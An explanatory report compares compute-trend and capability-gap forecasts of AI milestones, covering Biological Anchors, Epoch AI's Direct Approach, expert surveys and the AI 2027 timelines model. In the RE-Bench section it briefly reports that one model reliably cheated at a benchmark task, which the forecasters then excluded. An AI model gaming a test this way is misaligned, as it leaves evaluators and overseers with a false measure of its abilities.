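# Comparing structurally different forecasts of AI capability growth

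## Two kinds of forecast and what each one predicts

Forecasters of AI capability growth estimate when AI systems will first reach some milestone, such as being able to do all the work of a software engineer. The milestone is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Forecasters arrive at their dates in two different ways. In a top-down forecast, they predict capability from broad trends, chiefly growth in the computing power that companies use to train AI models. They estimate how much computing power the milestone needs and calculate when the trend will reach that level. In a bottom-up forecast, also known as a capability build, they list the abilities that AI systems still lack and estimate how long each will take to develop. Surveys and prediction platforms provide more dates, from people who may have used either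 method or simply guessed.

### A date from computing power

A top-down forecast takes a few lines of arithmetic, shown here with invented numbers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁷ FLOP and a forecaster believes the milestone needs 10³³. The gap is a factor of a million, or six orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten). If training compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year, about fivefold, it will reach 10³³ FLOP in 6 ÷ 0.7 years, a little under nine. The growth rate is realistic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI that training compute for the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year.

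This leaves out algorithmic progress. Researchers keep finding better training methods, so a given result takes less arithmetic each year. Say the requirement halves every year, which is worth 0.3 OOM. Forecasters fold the two trends into one quantity, effective compute: training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of the reference year counts as 10²⁸. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates in OOM add:

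years to milestone = (log₁₀ required effective compute − log₁₀ present effective compute) ÷ (yearly OOM from training compute + yearly OOM from algorithms)

Counting from today, the example gives 6 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3), or six years. If money or chips run short and training compute grows by only 0.2 OOM a year, the result is twelve years. If the milestone needs 10³⁶ FLOP and growth stays at its original pace, the result is nine years. The required level is hard to determine because nobody can look it up. Sarma and colleagues explain that forecasters have typically taken it from estimates of how much the human brain computes.

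Why tie capability to compute at all? The main reason is a set of empirical regularities that researchers call scaling laws. As developers train larger models on more data, the models' error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, roughly

error = floor + a × compute^(−b)

where the floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the removable part of the error by about 11%. But the curve is about predicting text. A forecaster who wants a date for automated engineering still has to assume which point on the curve goes with that ability, and the scaling law doesn't supply this.

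Developers also use compute outside training. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the study's expert panel concluded that scaling is running into limits on data and compute, and that the frontier is shifting toward reasoning and "inference-time compute", the arithmetic a model performs while answering. A forecast whose only compute input is training compute leaves out any capability gains from inference-time compute.

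### A date from missing abilities

This example of a bottom-up forecast also uses invented numbers, but compute is not one of its inputs. A forecaster decides that AI systems lack three abilities they would need to replace a software engineer. They can't retain what they learn over months of work (two years to fix), finish projects that take a person a month (four years), or catch their own mistakes without supervision (three years). The milestone is nine years away if developers must finish each ability before starting the next, or four years away, the time the slowest takes, if they can work on all three at once.

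The nine-year and four-year answers come from the same three numbers, but the models behind them differ in structure, meaning which quantities a model contains and how they are connected. The nine-year answer is the sum of those numbers, and the four-year answer is the largest of them. A parameter is a number inside a model, such as the four years for month-long projects, and changing it to six would leave the structure the same. The compute forecast and the abilities forecast differ more than these two models do, because they have no inputs in common.

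Actual lists of gaps come from testing models. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) found in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that the models of late 2025 were weak at long-horizon planning, tacit knowledge and some simple visual reasoning. Anthropic's Claude could sometimes do hours of work that would challenge a junior engineer, yet could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. Sarma and colleagues describe a more formal scheme by Hendrycks and co-authors, who split general intelligence into ten domains and score models on each. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the critical deficits. These lists soon go out of date, so a forecaster has to date the list as carefully as the estimates.

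The time horizon has become a common measure of progress in AI ability. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs a model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

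A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to measure it. In December 2025 METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, as Sarma and colleagues report. Four months later the longest 80% horizon of any model was still only 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The choice of tasks also matters. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If success falls as tasks get longer, the 50% horizon on those tasks was already longer than an hour and a half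 in 2024. But the workers judged whether output was minimally sufficient, so a horizon based on that standard is not interchangeable with one from METR's software tasks.

### The milestones behind the dates

Current forecast dates range from the early 2030s to the end of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier forecasting questions. Metaculus is a website whose users forecast many kinds of events and earn scores for accuracy. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. The newest survey is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026), whose results the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

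| Who forecasts | What has to be true on the date | Median date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | An AI system passes the site's own tests for AGI | about 2033 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Portfolio |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that a commercial system outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
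| AI experts, April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation is open to automation | 2098 | Portfolio |

Almost no two milestones in the table match. The Forecasting Research Institute's demanding milestone requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each profession, and to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the median year of 2050 applies only if they do. A forecaster who held exactly those views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would reach even odds somewhere between 2050 and 2065, so quoting 2050 without the condition makes the forecast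 seem earlier than it is.

Metaculus needs criteria that somebody can check. Sarma and colleagues argue that this narrows the target and probably makes its forecast dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions. In late July 2026, the site's question list showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one, so the choice of definition shifts the date by about four years even on one platform.

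The same people also change their forecasts over time, so each forecast needs to be listed with the date it was made. The Metaculus median was about 2070 in 2020, and the AI Futures forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, according to *a visualization of changing agi timelines* (2026).

A forecast of a narrow milestone can be checked against events. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. For the end of 2026, the experts expected 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. One measurement is limited evidence, but it suggests that the panel underestimated the pace of progress, and nobody could have noticed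 this from its AGI date.

### Existing, deployed, transforming

Forecasters' milestones differ partly because they have different moments in mind. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists when some system first has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when the capability is part of widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become measurable at scale. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

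The lag between stages varies, so one can't add a fixed interval to a date. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector trailed the first adoption by two to four decades. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months of launch, since software doesn't require rewiring a factory. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI systems might speed up their own deployment. The length of the lag has to be forecast too, and a model of capability alone can't do that.

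A milestone can also span more than one stage. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale at a bounded price, so a system that its developer kept in the laboratory would not count, however capable it was. Most panellists then have to agree that the system qualifies, which could take longer.

### Every task, or every occupation

The AI Impacts survey is the most striking example of how a forecast date depends on the milestone chosen. In the 2023 edition, the researchers surveyed gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to deployment, since they say full automation requires economic uptake as well as capability.

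AI Impacts defines both milestones in its survey by what is feasible, whether or not any employer has bought the technology. High-level machine intelligence is reached when unaided AI can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when, for any occupation, machines *could be built* to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

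This result is hard to make sense of. An occupation seems to be either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should already be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. The survey report makes the same point in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, with some exasperation, in *AI Impacts Survey* (2023). Different participants answered the task and occupation questions, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers. The gap is much smaller at lower odds. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and a 10% chance that they could do every occupation by 2037.

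The gap is smaller in the newer edition but still 56 years, with medians of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. According to Portfolio, the authors still don't know why it is so large, though they think differences in definition and question wording may contribute. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until 2026. About 10% of the people it invited responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

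AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the 2023 answers to the task and occupation questions, which gives even odds by 2073. Pooling corrects a bias in reporting, because the earlier task date has had far more publicity than the occupation date. But 2073 is not the date of either milestone, so nobody could compare a model's output with it.

A seemingly minor change of wording moved the median by more than half a century. The experts' 2050 and Metaculus's 2033 are only 17 years apart, and their milestones differ much more obviously than those two wordings do. The different definitions could account for the whole gap, or the gap might be even larger if both groups had forecast the same milestone. We therefore can't tell from the two dates whether the forecasters disagree about AI.

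Both forecasts should be restated in terms of the same milestone before they are compared. For a survey, this means asking everyone again. A model is easier to restate. In a top-down forecast, the milestone sets the required effective compute, while in a bottom-up forecast it determines which abilities belong on the list. Some disagreement will remain. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition.

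Three questions remain once the milestone is fixed. Do the two models differ in structure or only in their numbers? Which assumptions make their dates differ? Can both models represent the same unknowns, such as whether training methods will keep improving at their recent pace, so that learning the answer could change either date?

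## Top-down forecasts from compute trends

In a top-down forecast, the milestone arrives in the first year when the effective compute available for a training run exceeds the amount that the milestone requires:

arrival year = first year in which spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain > required effective compute

Training compute is the amount a developer spends on compute for its largest training run, multiplied by hardware price-performance in FLOP per dollar. The forecaster also has to state the requirement as effective compute, meaning the FLOP that the milestone would take with the reference year's algorithms.

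Forecasters project spending, hardware and algorithmic progress separately because each has its own limits. Spending on one training run can't outgrow the world economy, and chips can't get faster and cheaper forever. Nobody knows how far algorithms can improve. A single growth rate for effective compute wouldn't show which of the three slows first.

### Biological Anchors

The best-known early forecast of this kind is Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She released it in 2020 as a *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that many of its numbers were still changing. She defined transformative AI as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and tried to estimate when a project could afford the compute to train a single model with that effect.

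Nobody had built such a model, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. That question has several reasonable answers, which she called anchors. Epoch AI summarises them as follows.

| Anchor | What the training run has to match | Median FLOP, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
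| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with a brain's processing power and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after a million to a billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
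| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. For these, Cotra assumed that the model would do about as much arithmetic as a brain in each "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. She estimated how many parameters (adjustable numbers) a network of that power would have, and from this how many data points it would need in training. Then

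training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

The middle term is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This feedback comes almost at once when a model predicts the next word, but might take years when it runs a company. Cotra called this term her largest source of uncertainty, and her values for it span nine orders of magnitude.

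Cotra gave little weight to the anchors at either end. For the lifetime anchor, she reasoned that engineers rarely match nature's efficiency on their first attempt. If they did, a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, a game-playing system from 2019, would already have had a good chance of producing transformative AI. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each doing as much computation as a nematode worm.

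For the supply of compute, Cotra assumed that spending would double every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years, falling by at most six orders of magnitude. Algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, up to a cap that depended on the anchor. The result was about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

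According to Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts, by 2022 Cotra had moved her personal median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She moved it partly because she no longer thought the forecast required a model that could do almost any remote job. Automating most AI research would be enough, she now thought, because the automated researchers would soon develop the remaining capabilities.

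Even 2040 may have been too late a forecast. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that Cotra and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas it grew 10.7-fold a year according to Epoch AI's data. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5-fold, so the 3.6-fold figure probably includes the faster growth in spending that she expected before then. Closing a gap of twelve OOM takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold.

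Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year and Epoch AI at about 200%. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. She then assumed a slower pace for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a model that nobody has built. Alexander explains that later research found the measured pace varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

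Cotra's model also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had argued that the model was overconfident because Cotra used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress instead of ranges that could change over time.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) estimates the requirement without comparing models to brains. Epoch AI starts from the idea that a model would probably be transformative if judges couldn't tell its scientific writing from a scientist's. A scaling law then gives the compute needed to make the writing that good. Epoch AI uses the one that Hoffmann and co-authors published in 2022:

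L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the model's error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the floor, as before. Epoch AI's central values are A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

One can follow the calculation with the middle of each of Epoch AI's ranges:

1. Decide how much text a human judge should need before reliably spotting the machine. Epoch AI's 80% range is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint (on a logarithmic scale) of about 21,000.
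2. Allow for the judge's limitations. An ideal judge, who used all the evidence in every token, would need fewer of them. Epoch AI's median "slowdown factor" is 53, and 21,000 ÷ 53 is about 400 tokens.
3. Turn this into a prediction error. Each token shifts the ideal judge's log-odds by about L − E on average. Going from even odds to 90% confidence takes a total shift of ln 9, or 2.2, so L − E has to be 2.2 ÷ 400, about 0.0055.
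4. Find the cheapest training run with that error. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the compute is 6 × N × D. The cheapest combination is roughly 10¹⁵ parameters and 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens, which comes to about 10³⁴ FLOP.

This result is extremely sensitive to the human judge's abilities. Cutting the permitted error tenfold raises the required compute by 1 ÷ 0.34 + 1 ÷ 0.28, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. The slowdown factor runs from about 10 at its 15th percentile to 290 at its 85th, and that range alone changes the required compute by more than nine orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimated the slowdown factor by polling its own staff and calls it perhaps the most subjective input in the model.

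Epoch AI describes the requirement as a soft upper bound. A model that could pass as a scientist could also do the work, but developers may find a way to get high-quality reasoning with less compute than imitating human text takes, so the true requirement could be lower. The bound is soft because it holds only if the scaling law and the other inputs are about right. To get a central estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the bound's distance above 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in OOM, by 5/7. A requirement of 10³² becomes 10³⁰, and the 10³⁴ in the worked example becomes about 3 × 10³¹. Epoch AI also lowers the probability of requirements around or below 10²⁵ FLOP, since developers had already trained a model at that scale without producing transformative AI.

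The supply side starts with a training run that cost $61 million in 2023. At 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, this bought about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI assumes spending then grows 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year, much faster than the 34% to 91% it assumed until October 2023, when it switched from the trend for the very largest runs to the trend for all significant ones. It calculates FLOP per dollar from the speed of a $5,000 chip and its working life, which shortens when hardware improves quickly because owners replace chips sooner. For algorithmic progress, it starts from a rate of 0.4 OOM a year, measured on image models, and adjusts it for the possibility that progress towards transformative AI is faster or slower.

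All of these trends have ceilings. Epoch AI puts the ceiling on spending, for example, at between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output. As an input v approaches its ceiling c, the model replaces v with c × (1 − e^(−v/c)), which flattens the curve gradually.

Epoch AI runs the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of runs in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then. With the default inputs, the chance was 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI presents these figures as the output of a simple extrapolation, not as its considered view.

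The probability rises steeply until 2030 and then slowly, partly because there is a ceiling on spending for one training run. With world output at $117 trillion, that ceiling is between about $16 billion and $1.7 trillion. Spending that starts at $61 million and grows 2.5-fold a year reaches it between 2029 and 2034. If the compute requirement is still unmet by then, the rest has to come from better chips and algorithms, which may take decades.

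### When AI speeds up its own development

Cotra and Epoch AI both use growth rates as inputs that nothing else in their models can change. But AI systems already help write the code for their successors. If that help becomes large, progress towards the milestone will raise the growth rates.

In the invented example from the previous section, the gap was six OOM, and progress of 0.7 OOM a year from training compute and 0.3 from algorithms closed it in six years. Suppose that halfway there, AI systems become useful enough to double the pace of algorithmic research. The last three OOM then take 2.3 years instead of three. If the systems make that research ten times as fast, the last three OOM take less than ten months. The forecast now also depends on how much AI speeds up research at each level of capability, and there is much less data on this than on chip prices.

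Davidson's takeoff model (2023) includes a feedback loop in which more effective compute lets AI systems do more of the tasks in AI research, which raises effective compute further. According to Sarma and colleagues, the model's inputs include how readily AI can substitute for human researchers, and under a wide range of assumptions the time from AI that slightly accelerates research to AI that replaces researchers may be only a few years. They add that the rate and ceiling of automation are highly uncertain and affect the output most. According to Alexander, including the loop moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. The loop can't explain why progress was faster than Cotra forecast, because in early 2026 Alexander judged that AI's contribution to its own improvement had barely begun to matter. The newer AI Futures Model also has a research loop.

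Epoch AI's GATE (2025) combines a forecast of AI capability with a macroeconomic model of automation. When AI systems take over tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. GATE therefore calculates spending, whereas the Direct Approach uses a spending trend that Epoch AI enters by hand. Spending in GATE can grow faster than the historical trend if automation is profitable, or more slowly if returns are lower than expected.

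Neither loop necessarily produces explosive growth. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the growth rate keeps rising with capability, growth becomes hyperbolic and would reach infinity at a finite date. Real systems run into friction long before this and follow an S-shaped curve. Nobody yet knows where that friction begins for AI research.

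Epoch AI cautions that models without these loops can overstate the chance of very late dates. In such a model, a run whose trends stall cannot speed up again.

### How fast the inputs are growing

The table gives growth as a multiple per year.

| Input | Cotra (2020) | Direct Approach (2023) | Estimates from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4, from 2025 | 2.5 to 3.5 | about 2.5 |
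| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | from the trend in chip speed | about 1.5 |
| Training compute | not a separate input | not a separate input | 3.6 to 6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 to 1.4 | 1.8 to 6, before adjustment | 3 to 6, and up to about 60 |

The recent estimates for spending and hardware come from Genewein and colleagues, who multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25. They round this down to tenfold a year, or one order of magnitude (OOM), and describe it as towards the lower end of published estimates. Hardware improvement is the steadiest trend, having held for about six decades. For training compute, the lowest figure is the one behind Alexander's comparison, and the highest is sixfold, from the four- to sixfold range that Sarma and colleagues give for frontier models since 2010.

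Algorithmic progress has by far the widest spread. If the gap is again six OOM and training compute grows fourfold a year, closing it takes five and a half years if algorithms improve threefold a year, a little over four years if they improve sixfold, and two and a half years if they improve sixtyfold.

But these estimates measure different things. The low ones track the compute needed to match an old result on a narrow task. Genewein and colleagues give threefold a year for the image-classifier studies, which is high, since a 44-fold gain in seven years is only 1.7-fold a year. Their sixfold figure comes from modern models across many benchmarks. The estimate of about sixtyfold is for catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reproduce a capability that some developer already has. Followers can copy published methods and train on the leader's output, so they can need much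 less compute than the leader did.

Another measure is the price of running a model at a fixed benchmark score. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which this price fell five- to tenfold a year, or thirteenfold on average across reasoning, mathematics and science tests. Some of this fall came from competition between sellers, which doesn't make training more efficient.

To use the arrival equation, a forecaster needs the rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute required for a milestone that no system has reached. Nobody can measure this rate directly. Work at the frontier is probably the closest proxy, and it favours estimates nearer three to six than sixty, but even that work has to use a benchmark result in place of the milestone.

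### The argument and the objections to it

A forecaster who takes a date from compute trends relies on four premises:

1. Some amount of effective compute, used roughly as developers use it now, is enough to train a system that reaches the milestone.
2. Forecasters can estimate that amount, at least within a range.
3. Spending, hardware and algorithms will keep growing at about their recent rates, or slow down in ways that the forecaster has allowed for.
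4. Once the compute is affordable, some developer will use it for such a system, and no other shortage or restriction will cause a long delay.

Cotra's model then calculates the date by arithmetic. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model added little to its premise about growth, since if computing keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, it will eventually be cheap enough for anything. This is true, but "eventually" could mean 2035 or 2090, and the model is useful for telling these apart. Nostalgebraist also objected that the result depended heavily on a few loosely estimated inputs, including algorithmic progress, and this criticism has held up better.

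#### Compute does not determine capability

Critics argue that compute is not enough without good data and the right design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and a prominent critic of Biological Anchors, expected a paradigm change too abrupt to fit a smooth curve of algorithmic progress. Sarma and colleagues note that Cotra assumed, but did not demonstrate, that a model with as much compute as a brain would be as capable as a brain.

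Defenders reply that compute has been the main constraint in practice. Epoch AI points out that many of the designs behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to train them. Alexander adds that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had occurred by early 2026, and that scaling had mostly continued as predicted. Yudkowsky had also argued that if current methods were too slow, people would find better ones first, so he expected AGI sooner than Cotra did. Compute trends may therefore be a poor guide to how AGI will arrive, and the dates forecast from them may be too late.

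A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* argued that someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can still use Cotra's framework, by raising the compute requirement and replacing the trend in algorithms with one for data collection. The framework can accommodate these changes, but the date would then depend on a forecast of data collection, for which the compute trends provide no evidence. This is a problem for the Direct Approach, because the 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens in the worked example are far more than any developer has used.

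#### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Developers increasingly improve models in ways that the older scaling laws don't cover. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. Another is using more compute at inference time. As a result, two models with the same training compute can now differ greatly in ability.

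Alexander accepts that the trend of time horizons has a kink around 2024, when developers began using more compute at inference, and notes that Cotra's model had no input for this change. He thinks the effect was probably too small to matter across a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. This is plausible for a one-off gain. If reasoning at inference is worth a hundredfold increase in training compute, it brings the forecast date forward by two years at current growth rates. But his judgement is brief and not based on any measurement, and the gain might keep growing as developers spend more on inference.

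A forecaster can count the compute used for reinforcement learning as training compute and treat better use of inference as algorithmic progress. The same growth in hardware and efficiency also makes longer reasoning possible, as Genewein and colleagues observe. The Direct Approach is harder to adapt because its compute requirement comes from a scaling law for predicting text, and a model trained to solve problems may become a good scientist without becoming better at imitating how scientists write. This is another reason to treat the requirement as an upper bound.

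#### The required amount is unknown

Cotra's anchors range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, and the slowdown factor alone gives the Direct Approach a similarly wide range. Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes in the biological estimates can move the forecast date by decades.

Exponential growth limits how much this spread affects the forecast dates. Compute takes 23 years to grow by thirteen orders of magnitude at the rate Cotra expected, but only 13 years at tenfold a year. The extremes also tend to offset each other. Alexander reports that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates. He isn't sure whether the method worked as intended here or Cotra was lucky.

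However, this reply depends on growth staying fast. At tenfold a year, each extra OOM in the requirement adds one year to the forecast. When spending reaches its ceiling, growth drops to about 4.5-fold a year, and an extra OOM adds a year and a half. If algorithmic progress then stops too, leaving only hardware improving at 1.5-fold a year, an extra OOM adds almost six years.

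## Bottom-up forecasts from separate capabilities

To make a bottom-up forecast, forecasters list the capabilities a milestone requires, estimate how long each will take, and use a rule to combine those times into a date. In the earlier software-engineer example, adding the times for the three abilities (the sequence rule) gave nine years, and taking the longest time (the parallel rule) gave four.

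### How correlation changes the date

Forecasters rarely know the times exactly, so they also have to decide whether a delay in one capability makes delays in the others more likely. Suppose developers are working on three capabilities in parallel, and each capability has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If the three are independent, the chance of having all of them by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all three arrive by 2030 or none does, the chance is 50%. With ten capabilities, the chance is about 0.1% if they are independent and still 50% if they are perfectly correlated.

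Neither extreme is realistic. The capabilities all depend on the same chips, researchers and training methods, so they tend to arrive early or late together, but each also has its own difficulties. If the uncertainties follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7 between each pair, the chance of having all three by 2030 is about 31%.

Correlation also matters when times add. Suppose three capabilities must come in sequence, and each takes 1, 6 or 36 months with equal probability. The three medians add up to 18 months. If the times are perfectly correlated, the total is 3, 18 or 108 months, so its median is also 18. If they are independent, the median total is 43 months, because there is a 70% chance that at least one capability takes 36. But the chance of waiting 108 months falls from one in three to one in 27. So a forecaster can't assume that the sum of the median estimates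 is the median total.

### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project released AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over coding at the leading AI company in 2027. One of its supplements, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), contains a detailed bottom-up forecast. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch contributed their own estimates.

The milestone is a superhuman coder. A company has one when it could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent doing the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents don't have to decide which experiments are worth running. The milestone is reached once the system exists inside the company, even if no one outside can use it. The forecast assumes no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply-chain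 disruption.

#### Step one: saturating a benchmark

Lifland prefers the benchmarks-and-gaps method. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks such as making training code more efficient. METR has tested both people and models on these tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic use five of the seven, dropping one because a model can succeed at it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it.

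People who worked on the tasks for eight hours had a median score of 0.66. In April 2025 the best model scored about 0.6 when it could keep the best of many attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic consider the benchmark saturated when a model costs no more than a person and scores 1.5, roughly what they would expect from the best human. They fit an S-shaped curve to the record scores, assume that it levels off at about 2.0, and get a saturation date in 2026.

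The simulation uses an 80% range for the saturation date from each forecaster instead of using this result directly. Lifland and FutureSearch give September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic gives August 2025 to November 2026.

#### Step two: crossing the gaps

RE-Bench tasks are small and self-contained, and a program scores them. An engineer at an AI company works with huge codebases and often has no score to go by. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore list, in stages, what a model that saturates RE-Bench would still lack. They define each stage as everything in the previous stage plus one new difficulty, so the stages have to come in order and their times can be added. The table gives the forecasters' medians and 80% ranges, in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace.

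| Gap | What the AI must newly be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish long software projects, given clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Work with over 500,000 lines of code instead of 20,000 | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, with no tests supplied | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
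| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that interact | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Become cheap and fast enough to meet the 30-fold definition | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything else | Close whatever gaps the list misses | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
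| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation draws a value for each gap, with a correlation of 0.7 between the values. Because the ranges have long upper tails, the median of the simulated totals is higher than the sum of the gaps' medians.

The time-horizon gap has the most data behind it. Lifland expects a model that saturates RE-Bench to have an 80% time horizon of 0.5 to 15 hours, and he thinks the first stage requires a horizon of 8 to 1,000 hours. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of those ranges are about 2.7 and 90 hours, which differ by a factor of 33, or five doublings. He estimates that the doubling time at RE-Bench saturation will be 0.5 to 18 months, with a midpoint of three, so five doublings take 15 months. The simulation, which draws each quantity from its whole range, gives a median of 18 months.

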